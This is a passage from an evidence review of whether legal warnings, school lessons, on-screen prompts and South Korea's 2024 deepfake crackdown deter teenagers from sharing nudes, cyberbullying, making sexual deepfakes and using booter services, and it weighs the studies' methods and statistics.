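Campaign evaluations usually measure reach, and sometimes what people think of the campaign. *Think Before You Share* achieved more than 122 million social media impressions and 7.1 million completed views. In February and March 2025, researchers surveyed 573 teenagers aged 13 to 18, mostly from a market research panel, after they had spent up to 15 minutes looking at the campaign. Anglia Ruskin University's *Talk about awkward* reports that 89 per cent said the campaign made them think before sharing.

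That figure is almost worthless as evidence of deterrence. Teenagers said whether they agreed that "because of the campaign" they would think before sharing images, immediately after seeing a campaign with that slogan. Someone who would never have shared a nude could honestly agree, and so could someone who thinks for a moment and then shares it. The survey also had no comparison group that had not seen the material.

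In the same survey, 90 per cent of the teenagers and adults who answered agreed that they knew it was illegal for children to send each other explicit photos. Without an earlier measurement, nobody can say how much of that knowledge came from the campaign.

The Scottish sextortion campaign came even less close to measuring behaviour. Its social media adverts appeared 15.6 million times and produced about 98,000 website visits, or roughly six for every 1,000 appearances. The follow-up survey went to people who had attended the campaign's webinar or launch, and 59 replied. These measures were reasonable for a campaign meant to show victims and the adults around them where to get help, but they can't show whether anyone avoided blackmail.

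A before-and-after comparison gives better evidence, though it is still weak. In *Send me a pic?*, Barton-Crosby, MacNaboe and colleagues (2022) piloted an earlier, three-lesson version of the National Crime Agency's programme and tested five outcomes among pupils. Pupils blamed victims less afterwards, but the other outcomes, including willingness to seek help and confidence in supporting a friend, did not change. If the lessons had no effect and the five outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 23 per cent chance of at least one statistically significant result.

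Another reason to use a comparison group is that behaviour changes with age. OJJDP reports that in a 2019 US survey, 27 to 28 per cent of pupils in grades 6 to 8 had been bullied at school that year, compared with 16 to 19 per cent in grades 9 to 12. A school that had an officer talk to 13-year-olds and surveyed them again at 15 would probably find less bullying even if the talk had no effect. Sexting, by contrast, is more common among older teenagers, so a useful lesson could appear to have failed.

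### Programmes against cyberbullying

Of the three acts, only cyberbullying has many controlled studies that measured behaviour. A 2019 meta-analysis by Hannah Gaffney and colleagues pooled the results of 24 evaluations of programmes for school-aged children. According to a summary by Alderman and colleagues, the programmes reduced cyberbullying by 10 to 15 per cent and the number of victims by about 14 per cent.

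Joshua Polanin and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis in 2022, which covered 50 studies and 45,371 pupils with an average age of 13, according to *Umbrella review of meta-analyses on the risk factors*. They estimated that the programmes reduced how much pupils cyberbullied others by 0.18 standard deviations. At that effect size, about 57 per cent of pupils in the comparison groups cyberbullied others more than the average pupil in a programme did. If the programmes had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

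Suppose 16 pupils in a year group of 100 would otherwise cyberbully someone. Going by Gaffney's figures, a programme would reduce that number to about 14, or to about 12 going by Polanin's. That makes the lessons worthwhile, although most of the pupils who would have cyberbullied still would.

The true effect may be smaller, because nearly all of these studies rely on pupils' own reports, and pupils who have just spent weeks hearing that cyberbullying is shameful may be less willing to admit to it. Estimates can also be smaller when only rigorous studies are included. *Effects of ACT Out! Social Issue Theater on Social-Emotional Competence and Bullying* cites a meta-analysis limited to rigorous randomised trials that put the effect on being bullied at only 0.09. In Gaffney's review, however, randomised trials showed larger effects than weaker studies did.

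Researchers know much less about which parts of a programme matter. Polanin and colleagues looked for features that distinguished the more successful programmes and found few statistically reliable ones. *What Works in Violence Prevention Among Young People?* describes an earlier review of 45 bullying studies. The reviewers could not draw conclusions about specific components because the original reports left out too much information.

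It also describes a review of 16 bullying evaluations, three of which found small benefits for pupils aged 15 and over. One of these three programmes worked with individuals, classes and the whole school, and introduced rules. Another used videos and role-play to teach pupils to understand other people's emotions. The third taught ways to settle conflicts and set up peer support groups. Five of the other evaluations had mixed results, including some harmful effects.

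The evidence on cyberbullying from a Spanish programme called Prev@cib is similar. *Effects of Intervention Program Prev@cib on Traditional Bullying and Cyberbullying* reports that cyberbullying fell among pupils who took part and stayed level in the control group. The effect was small. The programme's theory concerns how family, friends and school influence pupils and how to give pupils more control over their situation, with no obvious role for fear of punishment.

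However, when Internet Matters asked 17 panels of young people how to tackle image-sharing, every panel put whole-school approaches in its bottom three. The young people immediately thought of assemblies. A programme like Prev@cib is very different from an assembly, but a school that announces a "whole-school approach" may have to persuade its pupils of that.

### Why a successful programme doesn't show that its warning works

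Suppose a school runs a programme that includes role-play, a new reporting system and ten minutes on the criminal law, and the number of pupils in every 100 who cyberbully falls from 16 to 13. The legal section may have produced all of that fall or none of it. It could even have made things worse, because the number would still fall by three if the other parts prevented four cases and the legal warning provoked one.

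This matters because schools rarely copy a whole programme. An officer with one free hour will probably keep the section on the law, which officers know best. The talk then seems better supported than it is, because the evidence is for the full programme. Alderman and colleagues cite a similar gap between information and behaviour in a 2011 review by Faye Mishna and colleagues, where online safety programmes clearly improved knowledge but did not significantly change risky behaviour.

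To test the legal warning on its own, researchers would randomly assign classes to the same programme with or without it, then ask pupils in confidence about their behaviour some months later. If the warning cut cyberbullying from 16 to 14 per cent, a trial would need about 5,000 pupils in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. Assigning whole classes could easily double that number, because pupils in the same class tend to behave alike. Judging by Gaffney's figures, an entire programme achieves roughly the same fall. Ten minutes on the law would probably achieve less, which helps to explain why nobody seems to have run the trial.

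A cheaper study could measure disapproval and the perceived certainty of punishment instead of behaviour. If the legal section changes neither, there is little reason to expect it to change what pupils do.

### Prison visits and frightening messages

Two older bodies of research seem to give opposite answers about whether frightening people changes their behaviour. The first is on "Scared Straight", a type of programme that became famous in New Jersey in the 1970s. Teenagers who had offended, or seemed likely to, visited a prison, where inmates described life inside in brutal detail. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials of these visits, conducted in the United States between 1967 and 1992. In the seven trials with usable figures on later offending, the visits raised the odds of offending by about 70 per cent. If 40 in 100 teenagers would have offended without a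 visit, about 53 would have offended after one.

The second is research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by describing something bad that could happen to them. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of more than 27,000 people in a 2015 meta-analysis. Fear appeals worked on average, with an effect size of 0.29, which means the typical recipient moved further in the intended direction than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. They worked better when they included advice on what people could do about the danger, and when the recommended action was a single one rather than a repeated one. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

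These findings are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Tannenbaum's meta-analysis combined attitudes and intentions with behaviour, and many of the studies it included measured them soon after the message. The prison trials counted offences over the following months. A teenager might well report on a questionnaire after a prison visit that they intend to obey the law, then be arrested months later.

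The people and settings also differed. Scared Straight brought together groups of teenagers who were already in trouble, or close to it, whereas somebody reading a leaflet about skin cancer has no such audience. The teenagers may have encouraged one another, admired the inmates or felt they had to prove that they weren't frightened. The trials show that the visits did harm, but not which of these was responsible.

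The dangers also differ, because many fear appeals concern health harms that people can't avoid by hiding the behaviour. Someone who smokes in secret still damages their lungs. Only offenders who get caught risk prison, however, and a prison visit makes that punishment more vivid without making it more likely.

Sending a nude of oneself is more like the health examples, because the picture can leak whether or not an adult finds out, and the sender can reduce the danger, for example by leaving out their face. A message about that risk could work much as Tannenbaum's results suggest. Forwarding someone else's nude is closer to the crimes that Scared Straight tried to prevent, because the offender faces consequences only if somebody tells.

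An ordinary lesson is much milder than a prison visit, so the harm in those trials is no reason to expect the same from a police officer's slides. The fear-appeal research does suggest that the slides would work better if they gave pupils specific actions to take. "You could go to prison for this" is frightening for a pupil who has just been sent a classmate's nude, but it doesn't help him decide what to do. He could follow the instruction "Don't pass it on, don't reply to the group, and tell Ms Khan" within a minute, provided that he trusts Ms Khan not to treat him as a suspect.

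## Do warnings shown at the moment of use work better?

An on-screen warning just before someone acts can stop some people, at least for the moment. It appears when it is needed, whereas a pupil may not be thinking about a school lesson when a nude arrives on his phone months later. However, none of the experiments described here compared a warning with a lesson, and most participants were probably adults. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from mentioning the law and how much from interrupting people.

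### Warnings against sharing sexual pictures

The experiment closest to image-based abuse is Australian. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) used a men's fitness website that a commercial agency had built for them. Between August 2019 and March 2020, they ran adverts on it for a fake pornography site that offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman, and 528 people clicked on the adverts. The researchers collected almost no personal details, but they had promoted the fitness website to young Australian men and believe most of the 528 were men aged 18 to 32.

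An algorithm randomly sent some of these people straight to the invented site's front page. Everyone else first saw a full-screen warning in the name of eSafety, the Australian regulator: "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18." One version added a nine-second animation in which a man uploads a picture and is arrested. People had to dismiss the warning to continue. The researchers then recorded how many clicked "enter" on the front page.

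| | No warning | Text warning | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the advert | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the front page | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Clicked "enter" | 61 (60%) | 76 (43%) | 94 (38%) |

The text warning cut the share who tried to enter by 17 percentage points. With groups of this size, the true reduction could be as small as 5 points or as large as 29. The animated version did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

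The text version of the warning stopped about 30 of the 177 people who saw it. Judging by the comparison group, about 106 of them would have clicked "enter" without a warning, and 76 did. In total, 79 people turned back at the warning, but the other 49 would probably have lost interest on the next page anyway.

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in the United Kingdom, where Pornhub showed a warning and a chatbot to people whose searches suggested they were looking for child sexual abuse images. Of the 2.8 million users who saw them, 82 per cent made no further search of this kind in the same session. Some would have stopped anyway, but the evaluation had no comparison group, so it can't show how many.

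The Australian experiment also measured interest in a website, not image-sharing itself. Some of the men may have wanted only the free pornography, and may have left because the warning made them wonder whether the site was legal. The warning was about images of people who look under 18, but the advert asked for pictures of women, so a man thinking of uploading a picture of his adult ex-girlfriend could decide the warning didn't apply to him. Prichard and colleagues expect a warning about sharing sexual images of adults without their consent would work better on such men.

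### Does legal wording add anything?

Both versions of the warning used the same legal text, and no one saw a neutral notice such as "You are leaving this website", so the experiment can't show whether legal wording works better than other wording. Any extra screen gives people a moment to reconsider and a button to go back, and some would go back whatever the wording.

An earlier experiment on the same fitness website did compare wordings. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2022), Prichard and other researchers used an advert for "barely legal" pornography, which emphasises how young the performers look. They randomly divided the 419 people who clicked it into five groups. Of those who saw no warning, 27 per cent turned away. About 52 per cent turned away after a warning that such pornography might be illegal, and about 49 per cent after a warning that police could trace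 users' internet addresses. Warnings about harm to viewers or to victims had less effect, with 38 per cent turning away after the weaker of the two.

At face value, even the weakest warning added 11 percentage points, and legal wording added another 14. But with only 65 to 100 people in each group, a 14-point gap is just small enough to be due to chance. This is fairly weak evidence that legal wording adds to the effect of an interruption, though the other experiments provide even weaker evidence.

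A much larger experiment tested whether the wording of a warning affects how many people seek help. In autumn 2025, Ó Ciardha and colleagues compared nine messages on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, a part of the internet designed to hide who its users are. Ahmia blocks searches for child sexual abuse images and instead displays a link to an anonymous self-help programme. On seven days, it showed a randomly chosen message with the link, about 163,000 times in total. People clicked 12 per cent of the time when the message was a neutral description of the programme. They clicked most often, about 20 per cent of the time, when it was about harm to children. Messages about arrest and the loss of one's job or freedom drew fewer clicks than that.

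The page's design seems to have mattered about as much as its wording. Before the experiment, 8.7 per cent of warnings led to a click. A simpler page with the neutral text raised this to 12 per cent, and the average across all nine messages was just under 16 per cent.

People who click for help may still keep searching. Searches for banned terms were about as common whichever message Ahmia displayed, so the experiment found no sign that legal wording deters people better than other wording. But it could have missed a difference. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so the researchers couldn't see whether someone who had read a warning searched again, and the message changed every day, which left each one little time to affect the total number of searches. Threats of arrest may also be less believable on a network built for anonymity.

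People's opinions about warnings seem to be a poor guide to how well the warnings work. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants thought messages about available help and personal benefit would be most likely to make someone seek help, but on Ahmia the messages about harm to children drew more clicks. The participants also thought legal messages would be the best deterrent, and that opinion deserves the same caution. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report on the Ahmia experiment, also includes a survey of more than 6,000 people searching for abuse images. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. However, people can easily say they have reflected, and these respondents were still searching for abuse images.

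In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared Google's old warning, which focused on how to report abuse images, with a new one about repercussions and therapy. They found that the new warning reduced further searches for such material by 3.8 percentage points. Google changed the format, the account of the consequences and the offer of help together, so any of these changes could be responsible.

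### Police adverts in search results

The best-known example of a legal warning aimed at young people concerns cybercrime. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, often for $10 to $20 a month, and many customers are young people who play video games. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show adverts to young people in the UK who searched for booters. One advert read "DDoS is illegal", using the usual abbreviation for the most common form of attack.

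In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared attacks on UK targets with attacks on US targets, because booter users in the two countries share a language and often the same forums. They scaled each country's attack count to equal 100 in June 2016 and measured how steeply it rose.

| Slope of the trend | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
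| While the adverts ran | −0.1 | 6.8 |

Attacks on France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia also kept rising until April 2018, when police shut down a large booter. In the UK, attacks did not start rising again until August, about two months after the adverts ended.

The contrast is striking, but it comes from one country over a few months, and the adverts were not the only thing that could have caused it. Just before they began, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for offences connected with a large booter, and attacks on UK targets fell by about 20 per cent for three weeks. That is too short to explain a pause of more than seven months. Home visits are a stronger alternative explanation. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, point out that the National Crime Agency was also visiting potential offenders and inviting them to workshops.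 Unlike an advert, a visit from an officer shows a teenager that the police know who he is. The adverts also reached few people at first, appearing about 12,700 times in January 2018 and drawing 517 clicks.

Booter users commonly told one another that attacks did little harm and were practically legal. Collier and colleagues believe the adverts worked by contradicting this just as newcomers were becoming interested, rather than by making people fear punishment. In the University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure*, Ben Collier called the effect "a little tap on the shoulder" and thought the adverts might not work on people already involved.

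Later campaigns did not clearly repeat the British result. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven campaigns that police ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, comparing each country with similar ones that had no adverts. Attacks fell by 36 per cent in Portugal and rose by 30 per cent during one of the Dutch campaigns. The other five campaigns showed no significant change. These comparisons would usually miss a 20 per cent fall, partly because weekly attack numbers vary so much and partly because the data show the victim's location but not the attacker's. The results therefore cast doubt on a large, reliable effect but don't rule out a useful one.

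The first of the Dutch campaigns also compared wordings. *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) describes how, between January and April 2021, Google rotated four adverts among people who searched for terms such as "how to DDoS". The adverts targeted people under 35 and those whose age Google didn't know.

| Headline, translated from Dutch | Rest of the message | Share of displays clicked |
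|---|---|---|
| DDoS ruins it for everyone | Your prank stops your friends from playing | 9.3% |
| A DDoS attack is illegal | It is an offence under the Criminal Code | 7.6% |
| Do you want to DDoS a game? | Learn about attacks and their impact | 7.0% |
| Play fair; losers do DDoS | Win by training your skills | 5.4% |

The advert about friends attracted significantly more clicks than the legal one, which fits the evidence that young people care more about their friends' reactions than about the police. But clicks measure interest rather than deterrence. If someone read "A DDoS attack is illegal" and closed the browser in fright, the legal advert would get no click even though it had deterred them. About 85 per cent of those who clicked left the next page immediately, so few can have read about the law or the legal alternatives described there.

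### Rules and reminders on platforms

Platforms can also display their own rules, whose penalties are small but likely and quick. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) tested this on r/science, a Reddit forum that had 13.5 million subscribers. Over 29 days in 2016, some of 2,190 discussions opened with a notice and the rest did not. The notice, reproduced in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, listed the kinds of comment that moderators would remove, including jokes, memes and abuse, and mentioned that there were 1,200 moderators.

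Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5 per cent chance of following the rules. The notice raised this by about 8 percentage points, which suggests that a trivial penalty can influence people who expect it. But the notice also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70 per cent, so it may have attracted better-behaved people without changing anyone's behaviour. It may also have given moderators more work. For every 100 newcomer comments without the notice, they would have removed about 48. With the notice, they would have removed about 66 out of 170. Matias also counted every kind of rule-breaking together, so the result doesn't show how much abuse fell.

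The largest trial of interrupting users before they post tested a prompt that mentioned no penalty. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) studied 219,052 Twitter users who tried to post a reply that Twitter's software classified as offensive. For six weeks in early 2021, a random half of them saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply first. They could edit it, delete it or post it unchanged.

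People in the prompted group sent 6.4 per cent fewer offensive replies than people in the unprompted group. When prompted, they posted 69 per cent of their replies unchanged, cancelled 9 per cent and revised 22 per cent. In a sample of the revised replies, only 37 per cent had become less offensive, and some people just put asterisks in the swear words. The prompt seems to have had some effect on later behaviour too, since 13 per cent fewer people in the prompted group went on to write five offensive replies.

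An interruption can therefore reduce abuse without mentioning punishment. The reduction was much smaller than in the Australian experiment, where the text warning cut entries by 28 per cent, but the acts and outcomes are too different for the gap to show what legal wording adds. As well as interrupting users, the Twitter prompt may have made them feel watched, because it appeared only when the software had detected something offensive. Katsaros and colleagues tested only one wording, so they couldn't separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of the pause.

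A reminder may need to come very close to the act. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) reports an experiment in which 4,081 people used a simulated social media feed. Some saw one of seven messages as they entered it, appealing for example to empathy, reputation or what other people approve of. None of the messages significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content. But with perhaps 500 people per message, the experiment would probably have missed an effect as small as Twitter's.

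### What carries over to teenagers

Prichard and colleagues could not recruit anyone under 18, for legal and ethical reasons, but they think their result should extend to 15-to-17-year-olds. They cite a 2011 study of warnings on legal pornography that might suggest otherwise. Adolescents in that study rated the message that police might be called as less effective than adults did, possibly because they didn't believe it. Prichard and colleagues reply that their own warning states a fact about the law, which teenagers have no reason to doubt. That is reasonable, but for teenagers who already know the law, the warning can only be a reminder.

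The other studies probably included some teenagers, but the researchers could not identify them. Many of the people searching on Ahmia were under 18, according to an earlier survey there, and booter attacks rise in the school holidays. In the Dutch test, Google put minors in the "unknown" age group. None of these studies reports separate results for minors.

The search adverts seem more relevant to sexual deepfakes than to forwarding. A boy who wants to make a fake has to find a nudify tool, and if he uses a search engine, it can show him a warning while he is still only curious. Somebody who forwards a nude to a group chat doesn't search for anything, so the warning would have to come from the phone or the messaging app, which would first need to recognise the picture. Nagaraj Rao and Thakur's *Think Twice Before You Search* examines how to design warnings for people who search for non-consensual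 intimate images, whether real or made with AI. None of the experiments above put a warning inside an AI tool, and the operator of a nudify tool has little reason to display one.

Adverts about deepfakes might also teach viewers less about the law than the booter adverts did, since most teenagers already know or guess that making a fake nude of a classmate is illegal. The adverts might still make teenagers feel that somebody had noticed their search.

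That feeling may not last. Twitter users were most likely to cancel or revise a reply the first time they saw the prompt, and more likely to ignore it each time after that. A teenager who dismisses several legal warnings and hears nothing more would learn that nobody follows them up. Little research has examined these longer-term effects. Safe Online (2026), a fund for children's safety online, observes that most of the evidence on such warnings concerns stopping further behaviour in the moment. Warnings are at least cheap to try. Moneva and colleagues put the cost of a four-week advertising campaign at about €2,800.

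A search engine company could test whether legal wording matters by randomly showing people who search for nudify tools a legal warning, a neutral notice or nothing, and counting how many then open a tool. If 50 per cent opened a tool after the neutral notice and 43 per cent after the legal warning, a trial with about 800 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A trial of school lessons would need far more people.

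## What happened when governments toughened the law and publicised it?

In August 2024, South Korea began trying to stop sexual deepfakes by raising the penalty, publicising it and sending the police to enforce it. The number of offences the police recorded rose steeply for about a year and then fell by roughly a quarter. The police attribute the fall to deterrence and may be partly right, but their figures also depend on how many victims come forward and how hard officers look for offences. In the United States, state laws against bullying seem to have reduced it modestly, though they mostly impose duties on schools rather than penalties on pupils.

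### How South Korea responded

The scandal began on 19 August 2024, when sexual deepfakes of students came to light at several universities, according to Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, published by the Korea Institute of Criminology and Justice. Six days later, an X user posted a list of hundreds of schools and universities whose students were supposedly victims. The images circulated in Telegram group chats, according to The Korea Times' *Minors most vulnerable to deepfake sex crimes*. One chatroom, where bots turned photos into fake nudes, reportedly had nearly 227,000 users. Since January, 186 students and 10 teachers had reported being victims. ABC News' *South Korea fights deepfake porn with tougher punishment and regulation* reported that nobody had confirmed the lists of schools, but many girls and women took their pictures off social media.

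Within days, on 27 August, local education authorities sent schools and pupils an urgent notice that deepfakes were serious, punishable offences that harm victims, not mere curiosity. The education ministry said schools could expel offenders, and the police threatened arrests. These warnings publicised the penalties nationwide and appealed to disapproval as well as fear. The police began a special crackdown on 28 August.

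Parliament passed a tougher law on 26 September. According to the Ministry of Justice (2024), it was promulgated on 16 October. The government had said enforcement would begin immediately. The table combines the penalties reported by CBS News and The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults* (2024).

| Act | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual deepfake in order to distribute it | Up to 5 years in prison | Up to 7 years |
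| Making one with no intention of distributing it | Not an offence under this law | An offence |
| Buying, keeping or watching one | Not an offence under this law | Up to 3 years, or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,600) |

For a pupil who faked a picture of a classmate, the change was smaller than the headlines suggested. Fakes of minors can also count as child sexual exploitation material, which a separate, harsher law covers. In September 2024, before the reform took effect, a police official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* warned that people who buy or possess such material face at least a year in prison. Even for fakes of adults, the maximum sentence rose only from five years to seven, a factor of 1.4. Under the decision rule, that increase would not deter somebody who thinks the chance of punishment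 is 1 per cent.

Other measures were more likely to affect the chance of getting caught. The police began working with Telegram in October 2024, and since June 2025 officers have been able to go undercover in cases with adult victims as well as child victims. The first crackdown ran until March 2025, overlapping with a year-long crackdown on all online sexual offences that began in November 2024. The police started another in November 2025.

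The publicity continued. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo told the cabinet in October 2024 that many offenders were minors who were unaware of what they were doing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*. He wanted the public to learn quickly that sexual deepfakes were a serious crime. Schools held two weeks of special lessons that December, and police officers gave talks when the new school year began in March. Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, ran a campaign with Pengsoo, a penguin character from educational television.

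South Korea therefore changed the severity and certainty of punishment, and what people heard about it, at almost the same time. Even if offending fell as a result, the national figures alone could not show how much the longer sentences or the school notices contributed.

### What pupils knew, and what suspects told the police

The best evidence on whether the message reached pupils is an education ministry survey conducted from 5 to 27 November 2024. It covered 2,145 pupils in the first two years of middle school or high school (roughly 12 to 17 years old). The Asia Business Daily's *Teenagers Who Answered "Deepfake Is a Crime" Cited 'Joke' as the Cause* reports that 97.2 per cent knew about the deepfake incidents in schools and 89.4 per cent said that making such images was a crime that deserved punishment. Girls were more likely than boys to say this (95.1 against 83.3 per cent), and most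 of the boys who didn't say it answered that they didn't know.

No earlier survey included the same question, so the results can't show how much the pupils had learned since August. They may well have known already. The special December lessons had not yet happened, and only 51.6 per cent said they had ever had school lessons on the proper use of deepfakes.

The ministry also asked why deepfake crimes happen in schools. Pupils could choose several reasons.

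| Reason | Share of pupils |
|---|---|
| As a prank | 54.8% |
| Sexual curiosity | 49.3% |
| Offenders think they won't get caught | 44.1% |
| Punishment is weak even for those who do | 38.2% |
| Offenders don't think it is seriously wrong | 31.4% |

The pupils were guessing at other people's motives, and few are likely to have made a deepfake themselves. But more of them blamed the low chance of getting caught than blamed weak punishment, which is consistent with Beccaria's view that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity.

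In August 2026, however, Cho Seung-no, who leads a police cybercrime team in Seoul, told a forum that young suspects often claimed they hadn't realised deepfakes were a serious offence. He said many young people treated them as entertainment to share with friends (The Korea Times, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*).

Both accounts could be accurate. The police caught 895 teenagers for deepfake offences in the year to October 2025, about one for every 2,900 of South Korea's roughly 2.6 million middle and high school pupils. If a tenth of all pupils, or about 260,000, don't recognise the offence, all the suspects could have come from that group. In that case, better information might have stopped some of them.

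But suspects have an obvious reason to tell police they didn't know. Cho's remark is also about seriousness, and a boy can know that something is illegal but think it no worse than riding a scooter without a helmet. After two years of headlines, arrests and school talks, it is hard to believe that many teenage suspects had never heard that deepfakes were a crime. More of them probably didn't connect the crime in the news with a joke about a girl in their class.

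In *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a study for Gyeonggi's women and family foundation, 백 and 박 (2025) cite the survey as a reason to change the lessons. They argue that pupils already know digital sex crimes are wrong and how much victims suffer, yet many still commit them. They recommend that lessons address pupils as bystanders instead of as potential offenders or victims, and teach what happens to a victim afterwards, when acquaintances contact her about the picture, spread rumours or blame her.

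Their evidence that knowing the law doesn't deter young people is weaker than their proposal. They cite a 2023 survey in which 19.3 per cent of young people had committed an offence, most of whom had also been victims. They call these offences digital sex crimes, but the survey was about "cyber violence", so the figure probably includes insults and other online abuse. The survey also covered different pupils a year earlier, so it can't show that those who knew the law broke it.

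### How likely was punishment?

Before the scandal, schools seldom punished pupils severely for deepfakes. Between 2022 and August 2024, school violence committees handled 629 deepfake cases, and schools expelled two offenders, or 0.3 per cent. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't claims aside, students receive slaps on wrist for deepfake porn* (2024) found that 347 cases ended with a penalty that did not appear on the pupil's academic record. Ninety-nine led to a heavier penalty, such as a change of class, a forced transfer or expulsion.

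The low number of expulsions makes schools look somewhat more lenient than they were, because Korean schools can't expel pupils before compulsory education ends after middle school. But they can transfer pupils to another school or class, and they seldom did. A lawyer told the newspaper that committees treat deepfakes as violence that doesn't happen face to face, and see no need to separate pupils who are already in different classes. The education ministry had claimed a few days earlier that such cases led to severe punishment, but pupils who had seen one handled at their own school would have known that this was wrong.

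The law also exempts children under 14 from criminal sentences, although a juvenile court can order other measures. The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* reports that 78 of the suspects caught by late October 2024, or 15.4 per cent, were under 14. Any who knew about the exemption had no reason to fear the seven-year maximum sentence.

Using foreign services also gave offenders some protection. According to police figures presented at the August 2026 forum, foreign messaging services and platforms replied to about 15,466 of 26,697 requests for data, or 58 per cent. An unanswered request doesn't always end an investigation, particularly at a school, where classmates may know who made the picture. The lack of a reply matters more when the offender is an anonymous member of a Telegram channel.

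Once a case reached the police, however, they usually found a suspect. According to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025), police solved 77.3 per cent of online sexual offences in the year to October 2025, up from 69.5 per cent a year earlier. For deepfakes the figure was 80 per cent. These rates are high, but they exclude images that nobody reported.

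The student survey suggests that this omission is very large. In November 2024, 2.8 per cent of pupils said that somebody had stolen their photos or videos and harmed them with an illegal deepfake. Among 2.6 million pupils, that would be about 73,000 victims. By late October that year, the police had received 964 reports from people of all ages. Some pupils may have misunderstood the question or described something that happened in an earlier year. But even if only one in ten was right, there would have been about 7,300 victims, more than seven times the number of reports. An offender's real chance of getting caught was therefore probably far below 80 per cent.

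### What the police counted

In the first eight months of 2024, the police received an average of 1.85 reports of deepfake crimes a day. The daily average rose to 17.57 in the week of 7 to 13 September, about two weeks into the crackdown, and fell to 2.86 by the week of 18 to 25 October. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*, the police attributed the decline to their arrests.

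That explanation is doubtful, because reports first rose ninefold in the fortnight when newspapers were widely covering the arrests, and teenagers can't suddenly have started making nine times as many deepfakes. It is much more likely that frightened people searched for pictures of themselves, found some that were months old and went to the police. Once most of them had done so, reports would have fallen whether or not anybody was deterred.

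The low point in daily reports didn't last either. The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives an average of 6.98 reports a day from the start of the crackdown to the end of November. Together with the earlier totals, this implies about four a day after 25 October, twice the rate before the scandal.

News reports give different numbers of deepfake cases for the following year, mainly because they count different things. The police recorded 1,553 offences under the law on "false videos" between November 2024 and October 2025. Adding deepfakes of minors that fell under the child protection law brings the total to 1,827. The police solved 1,462 of these cases and arrested 1,438 people.

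The police caught 3,557 people for online sexual offences of all kinds that year, and 47.6 per cent of them were teenagers. The Korea Times reports 1,761 teenagers, but that would be 49.5 per cent. The percentages that Financial News lists for the five age groups add up to exactly 100, so 47.6 per cent is probably right, which means about 1,693 teenagers.

The latest police figures, reported in a Korean newspaper (김, 2026, *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*), cover 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026. Officers caught 3,430 people, 44 per cent of whom were teenagers. Deepfakes made up 26 per cent of recorded offences, down from 35 per cent.

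Teenagers' share of deepfake suspects has also fallen, from about 81 per cent in 2024 to 62 per cent in the year to October 2025 and 59 per cent in the latest period. This doesn't necessarily show that the warnings in schools worked, because the new law also covers people who only buy or watch deepfakes, many of whom are adults. In one recent case, police arrested a man in his twenties who sold deepfakes to order and 112 men who had bought them. A few investigations like that can lower the teenage share even if pupils offend as much as before. The number of teenage suspects rose at first, from 411 in the first ten months of 2024 to 895 in the year to October 2025.

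Teenage deepfake suspects are also a varied group. Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*, describes a 15-year-old who made 590 videos of female celebrities and ran three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. In another case, four teenagers pressured victims into making real sexual recordings by falsely telling them that fakes of them were already circulating. Neither case has much in common with that of a pupil who fakes one picture of a classmate for a laugh, and a warning that deters one of these teenagers may not deter the others.

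### Did the crackdown deter anyone?

The police recorded 1,176 deepfake offences between January and October 2026, 26 per cent fewer than the 1,603 in the same months of 2025. The figures for each crackdown, which seem to use a narrower definition, fell by a similar 25 per cent, from 1,553 to 1,168. In June 2026, when the decline was already visible, the police attributed it to stricter law, intensive enforcement and firmly established awareness that deepfake sex crimes are always punished (장 (2026), in *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*, a Korean news agency's report).

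This is a claim about perceived certainty, and the police cited no measurement of it. Without one, the case for deterrence rests on the counts, which depend on several things besides offending:

$$\text{recorded cases} = (\text{offences} \times \text{share reported}) + \text{cases police find themselves}$$

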